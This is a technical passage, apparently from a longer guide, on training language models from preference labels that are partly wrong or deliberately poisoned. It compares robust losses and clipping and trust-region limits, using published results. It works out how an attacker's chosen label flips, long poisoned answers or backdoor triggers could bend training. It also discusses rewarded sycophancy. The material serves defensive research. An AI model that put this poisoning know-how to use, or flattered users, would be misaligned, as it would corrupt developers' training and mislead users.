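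A developer can use disagreement between raters to decide whose work to review, but should require other evidence, such as failed factual questions or several accounts run by one person, before excluding anyone. Where the dispute is about values, limiting the number of labels each account can give on a subject is a better protection than filtering out raters. The limit restricts an attacker who pretends to hold a minority view, while still counting people who sincerely hold it.

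## Training on preference data in which some labels are wrong

Some wrong labels reach training no matter how carefully developers check the raters. Developers can limit the damage by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Such changes can work well against random mistakes, but they help less when an attacker chooses which labels to flip, and they cannot remove a bias that most raters share.

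### What random flips do to the learned scores

Suppose that careful raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and that each label then flips with probability $e$, whatever the pair. The share of recorded labels that favour A is

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

If 90% of the correct labels favour A ($p$) and 20% of labels are flipped at random ($e$), then 74% of the recorded labels favour A ($q$). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap falls from $\ln(0.90/0.10)$, or 2.20, to $\ln(0.74/0.26)$, or 1.05. A still scores higher, because $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. Random flips bring a preference closer to 50%, but they reverse it only if more than half the labels flip.

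| Careful raters who prefer A | Gap with no flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Large reward gaps shrink the most. With 20% flips, no gap can exceed $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, however strongly careful raters prefer A. The gap for a 99% preference is 11 times the gap for a 60% preference when the labels are clean, but less than six times as large with 20% flips. A reward model trained on the noisy labels therefore undervalues clear differences, such as between a safe answer and a dangerous one, compared with slight ones.

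The smaller gap often doesn't change which answer is more likely under the policy. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the clean gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds of A by about 59,000, and the noisy gap of 1.05 multiplies them by about 190. But if B were 1,000 times as likely as A under the reference policy, only the clean labels would make A the more likely answer.

A developer also needs more labels when some are wrong. Flipping a fraction $e$ of labels at random multiplies a preference's distance from 50% by $1-2e$, so detecting the preference takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

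In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) worked out when a model trained on randomly flipped labels still ranks new answers correctly. They assumed a limited number of training steps, as is usual for language models. If the model's internal representations clearly separate the prompts that call for one response from those that call for the other, errors stay rare until the flip rate nears 50%. If the separation is poor, errors start to rise at much lower flip rates.

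Im and Li tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and two related losses on statements about a model's own behaviour, at flip rates from 0% to 50%. Accuracy fell at a lower flip rate for a set of statements about removing safety precautions than for another set that the model separated more than three times as widely. A smaller model, which separated both sets less well, was less robust on both. These tests measured only whether the model ranked the answers correctly, so the score gaps could have shrunk a lot without lowering accuracy.

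Random flips can do more harm in practice than the formula for $q$ suggests. Most preference datasets contain each pair only once, so correct labels on other pairs can counteract a flipped one only if the model treats similar pairs alike. A model that trains for too long can memorise the flipped label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flips can lower a model's win rate by 30%.

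### When flips fall on chosen pairs

In the running example, a flip rate of 20% means 2,000 of the week's 10,000 labels are wrong. Every majority preference survives if the flips are random, but an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can reverse a 90% preference on any question with fewer than 5,000 comparisons, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of 100 hostile flips.

Honest mistakes can also do this kind of damage if they occur in comparisons where one option is clearly better. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, trained simulated robots on comparisons of their movements and flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest true difference in quality. With about 6% of the labels flipped, one robot reached 94% of the performance it achieved when trained on the true reward, but with about 25% flipped, it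 reached only 9%.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Let $m$ be the margin by which the policy's implied scores favour the labelled winner, so that the ordinary DPO loss for a pair is $\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$. Label smoothing treats every label as having a probability $e$ of being wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m)$$

Label smoothing applied to DPO is called conservative DPO, or cDPO. For a single label, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln((1-e)/e)$, which is 1.39 when $e$ is 20%, whereas ordinary DPO would keep increasing the margin. Smoothing stops the policy from becoming too confident in any one label.

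Smoothing shrinks the score gap further rather than undoing the effect of the flips. In the example, the flips have already reduced the share of recorded labels favouring A from 90% to 74%. Smoothing then trains the policy as if the share were 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.2, or 64%, which lowers the gap from 1.05 to 0.59.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a loss that does recover the original preference, called robust DPO or rDPO. It subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it:

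$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}$$

To see why this works, let $m$ be the margin for the true winner. The label is correct with probability $1-e$ and flipped with probability $e$, so the average of the numerator is

$$(1-e)\big[(1-e)\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)\big] + e\big[(1-e)\ell(-m) - e\,\ell(m)\big] = (1-2e)\,\ell(m)$$

Dividing by $1-2e$ recovers the loss that clean labels would have produced. In the example, rDPO corrects the recorded 74% to (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 90%. The correction works only if every label has the same chance of being flipped and the developer knows that chance.

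Suppose a user asks when a treaty was signed, and answer A gives the right year while answer B gives the wrong one. Careful raters always choose A, but 20% of the labels flip ($e = 0.2$). The policy already favours A by a margin of 2. In ordinary DPO, a label moves the policy towards its winner with strength $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is 2 if the label favours A and −2 if it favours B. cDPO subtracts $e$ from this strength, and rDPO adds $e/(1-2e)$, or 0.33.

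| Loss | Weight of a label for A | Weight of a label for B | Average push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, no flips | 0.12 | None occur | 0.12 |
| Ordinary DPO, 20% flips | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| cDPO, 20% flips | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| rDPO, 20% flips | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.12 |

With 20% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO pushes the policy back towards B once the margin exceeds 1.39. rDPO restores the push that clean labels would give, but it gives every label more weight, including the wrong ones. A flipped label has a weight of 1.21 instead of 0.88, so the method relies on having enough correct labels to outweigh it.

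The larger weights make training noisier, so rDPO needs more data. For log-linear policies with $d$ adjustable weights and $n$ preference pairs, Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the shortfall in reward is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

if the original model's answers cover the range of features well enough. To match the guarantee for DPO on clean data, rDPO again needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs.

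rDPO has another weakness when each pair has only one label. Its weight never falls below $e/(1-2e)$, even once the policy agrees strongly with the label, so training keeps widening the margin until something else stops it. The weight in ordinary DPO shrinks towards zero. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the policy's weights stay within a fixed range.

### Treating wrong labels as exceptions

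A developer who does not know the flip rate may still expect wrong labels to be rare. R3M, the method that Bukharin and colleagues propose, gives every pair $i$ its own correction $\delta_i$ and charges a cost for using it:

$$\min_{r,\,\delta}\; \sum_i \Big[-\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i}) + \delta_i\big) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|\Big]$$

Training can account for an implausible label with a correction instead of changing the scores to fit it. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps most corrections at zero. If the current margin is $m$, the best correction is $\ln((1-\lambda)/\lambda) - m$, or zero if that is negative.

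In effect, R3M caps the weight of each label at $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a label for B in the treaty example has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.88, while a label for A keeps its weight of 0.12. The cap also applies to correct labels to which the model assigns a low probability. R3M therefore has the same drawback as KTO, which may ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

Xu and colleagues try to predict which labels are wrong. Their method, FA-DPO, gives each pair its own flip rate $\varepsilon$ and uses the loss

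$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

A small logistic model estimates each pair's flip rate $\varepsilon$ from the length of the two answers, their probability under the policy, and the policy's implied scores. Training first lets the policy learn general patterns, then fits the logistic model, and then updates the two in turn. A pair has no effect on the policy if its estimated flip rate is 50%, and training reverses its label if the rate is higher.

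FA-DPO depends on two assumptions that are hard to check separately. Xu and colleagues proved that the policy learns the correct preferences if the estimated label-flip rates are correct, and that the flip model converges quickly if the policy already reflects the correct preferences. Neither proof covers the start of training, when both the flip rates and the policy could be wrong.

### Preparing for the worst labels

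Distributionally robust methods train for the worst dataset within a chosen distance of the recorded one. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, allow for changes in the mix of user groups, in the prompts and in the labels. For the labels, they suppose that an opponent can flip up to a share $\rho$ of the probability on each pair. The worst case then has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}} = \ell(m) + \rho\,\max(m, 0)$$

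The label part of TPO is closely related to label smoothing. Since $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the cDPO loss equals $\ell(m) + e\,m$, which is identical to the label part of the TPO loss when the policy agrees with the label and $\rho$ equals $e$. When the policy disagrees, TPO instead gives the label its full DPO weight, so a flipped label in the treaty example keeps a weight of 0.88. The label part of TPO therefore limits overconfidence but doesn't protect against an implausible label.

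The limit on each pair also rules out the most damaging attacks. With $\rho$ at 5%, the attacker can make every label slightly less reliable but cannot flip all the labels on one topic.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) allow for an attacker who can flip any $K$ labels. They start from their earlier result that, for log-linear policies, a flip shifts the gradient by $\beta\,\Delta\psi$, where $\Delta\psi$ is the difference between the two answers' features. Before training starts, a developer can therefore calculate how much damage a flip on each pair could do, without knowing which labels are wrong.

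Their method, Trim-K, removes the $K$ pairs on which a flipped label would do the most damage. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Both also lose information from correctly labeled pairs, because the pairs with the largest differences between answers are among the most informative. The guarantee holds only if $K$ is at least the true number of flips, but setting $K$ too high discards more good data.

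### How the losses performed in tests

Xu and colleagues tested label flips that follow a pattern. They used a logistic model of features such as answer length to choose which labels to flip in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and then trained several models on the altered data. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of clean test pairs that each model ranked correctly. The last column shows the percentage of each model's answers that GPT-4o preferred to those of the model before preference training, counting ties as half.

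| Loss | Pythia-1B, 20% flips | Pythia-1B, 40% flips | Llama-3.1-8B, 20% flips | Llama-3.1-8B, 40% flips | Llama-3.1-8B win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.6 | 51.9 | 73.9 | 65.0 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 59.0 | 53.9 | 75.2 | 65.7 | 56.1 |
| rDPO | 61.7 | 47.7 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 55.9 |
| FA-DPO | 69.8 | 70.8 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 68.5 |

When 40% of the labels were flipped, cDPO and rDPO gave little or no advantage over ordinary DPO, probably because both assume the same flip rate for every pair. FA-DPO did much better, but the test favored it because the simulated flips came from the same kind of model that FA-DPO uses to predict them. The researchers did make the task harder by letting FA-DPO use length as its only feature. Real mistakes may not follow any pattern in such features.

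Ranking accuracy can also exaggerate the harm to a model's answers. With 40% of the labels flipped, Pythia-1B trained with DPO ranked 51.9% of pairs correctly, but its answers won 64.4% of comparisons, against 69.8% for FA-DPO. When the researchers added no flips to UltraFeedback, FA-DPO ranked more pairs correctly than DPO, but their win rates were almost equal, at 66.9% and 67.0%. Correcting for any errors already in the labels did not improve the answers on this dataset.

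Wrong labels did more damage on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with much larger differences between the preferred and rejected answers. Flipping 10% of the labels cut DPO's win rate from 87% to 34%, while FA-DPO's win rate stayed at 89%. DPO's ranking accuracy fell only from 99% to 94%, so a developer who relied on that measure would have missed most of the damage.

To test flips chosen by an attacker, Yang and colleagues flipped the labels on 30% of 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset. They measured the KL divergence between each trained policy and one trained with DPO on clean labels, so lower is better. When the attacker flipped the pairs on which a flip does the most damage, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version to 0.064.

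Trim-K helped much less when the attacker aimed at a particular policy, because the flipped labels were less concentrated on the pairs it removes. When both methods were penalised for moving away from the starting weights, Trim-K had a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for DPO. In further tests with smaller attacks, losing information through the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack. The main experiment trained only a simple log-linear policy on sentence features, so its results may not carry over to a full language model.

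Jian and Yang trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on preference data with labels flipped either at random or by an attacker. Accuracy fell with every loss as the share of flipped labels grew. rDPO did best against random flips, as its design would suggest. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest score differences, Dr.DPO, an earlier distributionally robust method, did well at low flip rates, and TPO did best at higher ones.

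Robust losses can also do worse than ordinary DPO when the data has a different problem from the one they were designed for. In another test by Jian and Yang, the raters' preferences changed between training and testing. On the Llama model, DPO ranked 86.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 82.9% for Dr.DPO and 85.3% for WDPO, which allows for shifts in the whole dataset.

The best results for rDPO come from a setting that meets its assumptions. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. An automatic sentiment score, which was 0.99 after training on clean labels, fell to 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO but stayed at 0.99 with rDPO. cDPO scored lower than DPO, which fits the calculation above, where smoothing shrinks the gap further. But when the researchers trained a reward model and then used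 PPO, smoothing raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87 and the unbiased loss raised it to 0.94.

Some tests used human labels without adding any flips. Bukharin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. It won 64% of comparisons with its starting version after training with R3M, and 60% after DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 62% and 58%. A simpler method did about as well on summaries but worse on dialogue. It trained the model once, discarded the pairs whose labels were improbable under the model, and trained again.

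These gains suggest that correcting for errors already in the labels can help. They are weaker evidence than the tests with deliberately flipped labels, because nobody knew which labels were wrong and a language model judged the answers. Claude 3 agreed less often with the labels R3M treated as exceptions, which supports the method, but Claude 3 and the trained model could share the same mistaken preferences.

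### What the theory guarantees

For offline learning from a fixed dataset, Bukharin and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds even if an attacker chooses which labels to corrupt. Suppose that $s$ of $n$ labels are corrupted and that there are $D$ combinations of prompt and answer. Then the squared error in the learned score gaps, averaged over the training pairs, is at most of the order of

$$\frac{s}{n} + \frac{D}{n}$$

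The first term depends on the share of corrupted labels, so it approaches zero as the dataset grows if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. The second term is the error that remains even when all labels are clean.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks, in several ways:

- It covers an average, so a rare subject can still go badly wrong. In the earlier example of the product with 150 comparisons among 10,000, an attacker changed the gap from 2 to −0.9. That adds only 0.13 to the average squared error.
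- The constants in the proof are large. Even at their most favourable, 1% corrupted labels allow an average squared error of about 2.6, or a typical error of 1.6 in each gap.
- The proof sets the cost of using a correction so high that every correction is zero. R3M then becomes ordinary training, so the theorem shows that ordinary training tolerates a few bad labels but not that R3M tolerates more.

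Yang and colleagues have similar difficulty proving an advantage for Trim-K. They bound how far an attack can move the gradient from its clean value, including the error from discarding good pairs. For ordinary DPO, the shift is at most the sum of the $K$ largest possible shifts, divided by the number of pairs. The simplest bound for Trim-K adds two terms to that quantity, so it is never lower. Trim-K can still do better on real data if the policy learns much the same thing from the remaining pairs as it would from the ones removed, as apparently happened in the first experiment.

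In online learning, comparisons arrive one after another and the developer uses the results so far to decide what to do next. Consider one question on which careful raters prefer A with probability $p$, and suppose that the developer always releases the answer with more votes. If an attacker can flip at most $C$ labels in total, then, apart from chance variation, B can lead only while the number of comparisons $n$ satisfies

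$$n \le \frac{C}{p - \tfrac12}$$

With $p$ at 90%, 100 flips can keep B ahead for at most 250 comparisons. The damage depends on the number of flips, not on how long the system runs. But an attacker who can flip a fixed share of all future labels can keep B ahead forever if that share exceeds $p - \tfrac12$, which is 40% here.

This recovery requires raters to keep comparing A with B. In repeated fine-tuning, early flipped labels can make the policy stop producing A, so later raters never see A and cannot correct the mistake. A developer can reduce this risk by including some answers from older models in the comparisons.

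### When the flip rate is unknown or uneven

Developers seldom know how many of their labels are wrong. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data are noisy. In dialogue training on the same dataset, R3M treated only 1.2% of the labels as exceptions. These figures measure different things, since a near-tie can produce a noisy label that doesn't look like an exception, but they would lead a developer to choose very different settings.

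A wrong estimate can do real damage. The following table gives the preference that rDPO learns when 74% of the recorded labels favour A and the true figures are $p$ = 90% and $e$ = 20%:

| Assumed flip rate | Learned preference for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 30% | 110%, which is impossible | Grows until training stops |

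If the estimated flip rate, the share of preference labels that are reversed, is too low, some of the noise goes uncorrected, while an estimate that is too high can make the policy extremely confident. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, which tests different values on labels kept out of training. But those labels contain the same errors, so a value can score well because the model trained with it predicts the mistakes. Golden questions, which have known answers, give a better estimate of how often raters make mistakes, though mainly on easy questions.

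If errors are more common on some subjects than others, rDPO can correct the labels by the wrong amount even when $e$ equals the true average flip rate. Suppose that careful raters prefer A 90% of the time on every subject, but 40% of labels are flipped on half the subjects and none on the other half. The average flip rate is 20%. With $e$ set to 20%, rDPO's target preference for A on the clean subjects is 117%, which is impossible, and the policy becomes overconfident. On the noisy subjects, the policy learns a preference of only 63%.

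If more than half the labels on a subject are wrong, rDPO makes the reversal worse, because it moves every recorded preference further from 50%, whichever side it is on. With 60% of labels flipped, 42% of the recorded labels favour A, which gives a gap of −0.32, in favour of B. rDPO widens this gap to −0.55.

### Why labels alone cannot reveal a majority's bias

All of these corrections need an assumption about which labels to trust. If 74% of the labels favour A, careful raters might prefer A 74% of the time, with no labels flipped. They might instead prefer it 90% of the time with 20% of the labels flipped, or 10% of the time with 80% flipped. The usual assumption that $e$ is below 50% excludes the last explanation, but nothing in the labels supports that assumption.

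The same problem arises for a bias that has nothing to do with random flips. Let $\Delta r$ be the true difference in quality between two answers, and $\Delta b$ the extra pull that a shared bias exerts on the raters. They choose the first answer with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\Delta r + \Delta b)$$

A second group of raters could have no bias but value the feature that biases the first group, so that the true difference in quality for them is $\Delta r + \Delta b$. They would choose the first answer with the same probability as the first group. Any dataset is therefore equally likely to come from either group, however many labels the developer collects. A training method that uses only the labels has to treat the two groups alike, so if they need different models, it will be wrong for at least one of them.

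In the earlier sycophancy example, raters picked the answer that agreed with a mistaken user 60% of the time. They might have been flattered by it, or they might have sincerely thought a gentler answer was better. A developer would want to correct the effect of flattery but perhaps not a sincere preference for gentleness, and a better loss function would not reveal which one led to the raters' choices.

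Predicting flips from the features of a pair doesn't avoid this problem. FA-DPO uses how much two answers differ in length but not which one is longer. If most raters favour long answers, it can learn to estimate a higher flip rate when the lengths differ greatly, but the estimate is the same whether the longer answer won or lost. A developer could add a feature for which answer is longer, but would then have to decide how much of the preference for length was a mistake.

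Robust losses can strengthen a majority's bias. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer an answer with an impressive-looking but broken link, while the other 30% click the link and choose the alternative. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, rDPO turns the 70% preference into 83% and almost doubles the score gap, from 0.85 to 1.61. R3M may treat the careful minority's labels as exceptions because they contradict what the model has learned.

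Identifying such a bias therefore requires an outside standard, such as a set of comparisons that experts have checked. The set can be fairly small if the bias is consistent. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time and experts who check the facts would choose it 50% of the time, about 200 expert comparisons would be enough to detect the difference 80% of the time.

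## Limiting the effect of one batch with clipping, trust regions and KL penalties

Some bad feedback gets past the checks on raters and the robust losses, so a developer may also want to limit how much any one batch can change the model. The common limits restrict different things:

| Limit | What it restricts | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | The length of the gradient | Zero |
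| PPO's ratio clipping | The incentive to change a token's probability | The policy that wrote the batch's answers |
| Trust region | The distance between two distributions over the next token | The policy that wrote the batch's answers |
| KL penalty | Nothing outright, but it makes distance costly | The reference policy |

None of these limits depends on whether a label is right. They slow down good and bad changes alike.

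### What gradient clipping bounds

The gradient for one preference pair is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's weights, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Per-example clipping shortens any gradient $g_i$ that is longer than a bound $C$:

$$\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right)$$

With batch size $B$ and learning rate $h$, a plain gradient step then changes the weights by $-\frac{h}{B}\sum_i \bar g_i$. Suppose an attacker replaces $k$ of the pairs. Only those $k$ terms change. The old and new gradients each have length at most $C$, so they differ by at most $2C$, which happens when they point in opposite directions. The step therefore moves by at most

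$$\frac{h}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert \bar g'_i - \bar g_i \rVert \;\le\; \frac{2hkC}{B}$$

Suppose the developer in the running example goes through the week's 10,000 comparisons once, in 100 batches of 100. If 100 of the comparisons are hostile, their direct effects add up to at most $2hC$, however they are spread over the batches. The longest possible step is $hC$, so the attacker controls the equivalent of at most two full steps out of 100. This bound leaves out indirect effects, since a change in the weights also changes the gradients of later honest pairs.

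The attacker's two steps out of 100 can still matter because honest gradients partly cancel. If the honest gradients average $0.1C$ in a consistent direction, 100 steps move the model by $10hC$, five times the attacker's maximum of $2hC$. If only 50 honest comparisons mention a product, the honest gradients may move the model far less in the relevant direction than the attacker's do.

The bound also grows with the number of pairs one person supplies. A rater who contributes 4% of the data, as the most active raters at Anthropic did on average, has about four pairs in a batch of 100. A developer could instead sum each rater's gradients and clip the total at $C$, which would limit the rater's effect to $2hC/B$ regardless of how many pairs they judged.

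Clipping can help against flipped labels because DPO gives implausible labels more weight. In the earlier treaty example, a flipped label had a weight of 0.88 and a correct one 0.12. If $C$ is low enough to shorten both gradients to the same length, the 80% of labels that are correct outweigh the 20% that are flipped. This works much like the cap on label weights in R3M and has the same drawback.

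At the start of DPO training, however, every label has a weight of 0.5. A flipped label therefore produces a gradient of the same length as the correct label would, but in the opposite direction, and clipping shortens both equally. Clipping also keeps the direction of each gradient, so it does little to counter a preference that most raters share.

In the log-linear policies used for the theory of label flips, the weights multiply features of length at most 1, so a step that moves by $2hkC/B$ changes the log-odds between two answers by at most $4hkC/B$. For a neural network, there is no comparably simple way to convert a bound on the weights into a bound on behaviour, and a small change in the weights can have a large effect on a few prompts.

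Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of defence on small classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They observed that poisoned examples tended to have larger gradients than clean ones, and trained with a method from privacy research that clips each example's gradient and adds random noise. The method made the classifiers more robust to several attacks, even with too little noise to give meaningful privacy, but failed against one strong attack that they considered unrealistic. It is uncertain how far this applies to preference data, since a flipped label needn't produce an unusually large gradient.

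### Clipping the whole batch, and adaptive optimisers

Language model training more often clips the average gradient of the whole batch. This limits the length of the step but not the influence of any one example. Suppose 99 honest pairs each have a gradient of length 1 in the same direction, and one hostile pair has a gradient of length 500 in the opposite direction. The average is (99 − 500)/100, or −4.01. Clipping it to a length of 1 gives −1, a full step in the attacker's direction. If the developer had clipped each pair's gradient to a length of 1 before averaging, the average would have been 0.98.

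Replacing a single pair has therefore changed the step by $2hC$, the largest change possible, and a bigger batch wouldn't lower this bound. A gradient 500 times the normal length is extreme, but gradient lengths do vary in preference training. DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so an attacker who writes whole pairs could probably produce longer gradients by writing longer answers.

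Adaptive optimisers such as Adam complicate both kinds of clipping. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The step therefore depends much less on the size of the gradients, which is what clipping controls.

Take a weight whose gradient has long been close to zero, and suppose a poisoned pair gives it a gradient $g$ in one batch. With common settings, which keep 90% of the running average of gradients and 99.9% of the running average of squares at each step, Adam moves the weight by about

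$$h\,\frac{0.1\,g}{\sqrt{0.001\,g^2}} \approx 3.2\,h$$

The size of $g$ cancels in Adam's update, so clipping it to a tenth of its length would change almost nothing, unless $g$ became so small that the tiny constant Adam adds to the denominator mattered. The running average also carries the poisoned gradient into later batches. If the weight receives no further gradients, it moves by about $32h$ in total. The bound of $2hkC/B$ still holds for the average gradient passed to Adam, but not for the step Adam takes.

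### PPO's clipped objective

PPO works on probabilities instead of weights. Let $r_t$ be the probability that the current policy gives to a token, divided by the probability it had under the policy that wrote the answer. Let $A_t$ be the token's advantage, an estimate of how much better than expected the result was. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

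where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. A common value of $\epsilon$ is 0.2. For a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote the answer, the two signs of the advantage work as follows:

- With a positive advantage, the objective rises with the token's probability up to 0.12 and is flat above that. The incentive to raise the probability ends there. If the probability has fallen, even far below 0.08, the incentive to raise it remains.
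- With a negative advantage, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.08 and is flat below that. If the probability has gone up, even far above 0.12, the incentive to lower it remains.

Clipping doesn't change the gradient on the first step after sampling, because the current policy is still the one that generated the answers and every ratio is exactly 1. It can matter only when the developer takes further steps on the same answers. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who takes one step per batch is simply maximising the advantage. A wrong reward then has its full effect on that step.

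Many developers generate answers with one program and train the model with another. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two programs can compute slightly different probabilities for the same model. For rare tokens, this difference alone can push the probability ratio outside the clipping range before training has changed the model.

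Ratio clipping also doesn't stop a probability from moving past the clipping limit. A large first step can take one from 0.10 to 0.20 when the limit is 0.12. The gradient for that token then becomes zero, but nothing in the objective pulls the probability back to the limit. It can keep rising, because updates for other tokens change the same weights and Adam's running average still contains earlier gradients.

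Even if every token stays within the clipping range, the probability of a whole answer can change greatly, because it is the product of the token probabilities. If 50 tokens in a flattering answer each become 20% more likely, the answer becomes $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100, times as likely.

The ratio is also a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. Qi and colleagues compare a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The rare token's ratio is 100, far outside the clipping range, although its probability has changed by less than 0.01. The common token's ratio is 0.808, so clipping doesn't apply, although 0.19 of the probability has moved to other tokens.

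Because of this unevenness, clipping slows the rise of a harmful answer that the policy almost never gives, since it removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.0001 to beyond 0.00012. But a good behavior that the policy shows 99% of the time, such as beginning a refusal in the right way, can lose almost a fifth of its probability in one batch before clipping takes effect.

### Trust regions in place of ratio clipping

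PPO simplifies an older method, TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which explicitly limits the distance between the old and new policies. One measure of this distance is total variation, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Limiting the KL divergence also limits the total variation, since the square of the total variation is at most half the KL divergence.

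The reason for the limit is that training uses answers from the old policy to predict how well the new one will do, and the prediction gets worse as the policies move apart. Qi and colleagues worked out how much worse for a language model that writes answers of up to $T$ tokens. Let $J$ be a policy's average reward, $L$ the improvement that the old answers predict, $\xi$ the largest possible reward, and $D$ the largest total variation at any point in any answer. Then

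$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; L - 2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2$$

If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and answers have 100 tokens, $D$ must be under about 0.0007 to keep the last term below 0.01. The shift of 0.19 that ratio clipping allows is about 270 times as large. The inequality therefore explains why small steps are safer, but it guarantees little for steps that large.

A bigger problem for a developer worried about bad feedback is that $J$ is the average recorded reward. If raters overrate flattery, a trust region makes it more certain that training will increase a reward that favors flattery. Software can also check the distance only at points in the answers it has sampled. If no prompt in the batch contains a backdoor's trigger, the limit doesn't cover how the model responds to that trigger.

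TRPO's exact constraint is expensive to compute for a large model. Several recent methods approximate it or replace the clip with something smoother.

**DPPO** (divergence proximal policy optimization), from Qi and colleagues, removes the incentive to push a token further once the estimated distance between the two distributions is too large. The simplest version estimates this distance from the probability of the sampled token and the combined probability of all the others. With a limit of 0.15, it would stop a token's probability from falling from 0.99 to 0.80 but allow a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01. DPPO trained a 30-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics problems faster and more stably than GRPO. But because it lets rare tokens become likely faster, it would presumably also let a rare harmful answer become common faster if the feedback rewarded it.

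**TROLL** (trust region optimization for large language models) comes closest to a hard limit. Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, replace the new distribution at each token with the nearest one whose KL divergence from the old distribution is at most $\epsilon$. The replacement is a compromise between the two:

$$\pi \;\propto\; \exp\left(\frac{\eta \log \pi_{\text{old}} + \log \pi_{\text{new}}}{\eta + 1}\right)$$

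where $\eta$ is just large enough to meet the limit. Suppose the old policy split its probability evenly between two tokens, and an update would change this to 90% and 10%. If $\eta$ is 1, the new odds are the geometric mean of 1 and 9, which gives 75% and 25%.

TROLL applies the limit to this adjusted distribution, which the training objective uses. An extra term in the loss pulls the model itself towards the adjusted distribution, but the model can still exceed the limit. The calculation is practical because the 5 to 10 most likely tokens usually hold more than 99.99% of the probability, even though a vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens. On mathematics problems, models trained with TROLL had a success rate about 3 to 10 percentage points higher than those trained with ratio clipping.

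**CFPO** (clipping-free policy optimization), from Çağatan and colleagues, replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty:

$$r_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\epsilon}\,(r_t - 1)^2$$

For a token with probability 0.10, a positive advantage and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the penalized objective is highest at a probability of 0.12, where PPO's clipping removes the incentive to increase it further. With the penalty, this incentive has halved by 0.11, and above 0.12 the objective pushes the probability back down. The first step is the same as in PPO because the penalty's slope is zero at a ratio of 1.

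Çağatan and colleagues also tested CFPO with a reward model trained on preferences, which makes it the closest of these methods to the running example. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model either with CFPO or with RLOO, a method that used PPO's clip:

| Measure | Before | RLOO with clipping | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers | 3.5% | 18.2% | 17.1% |
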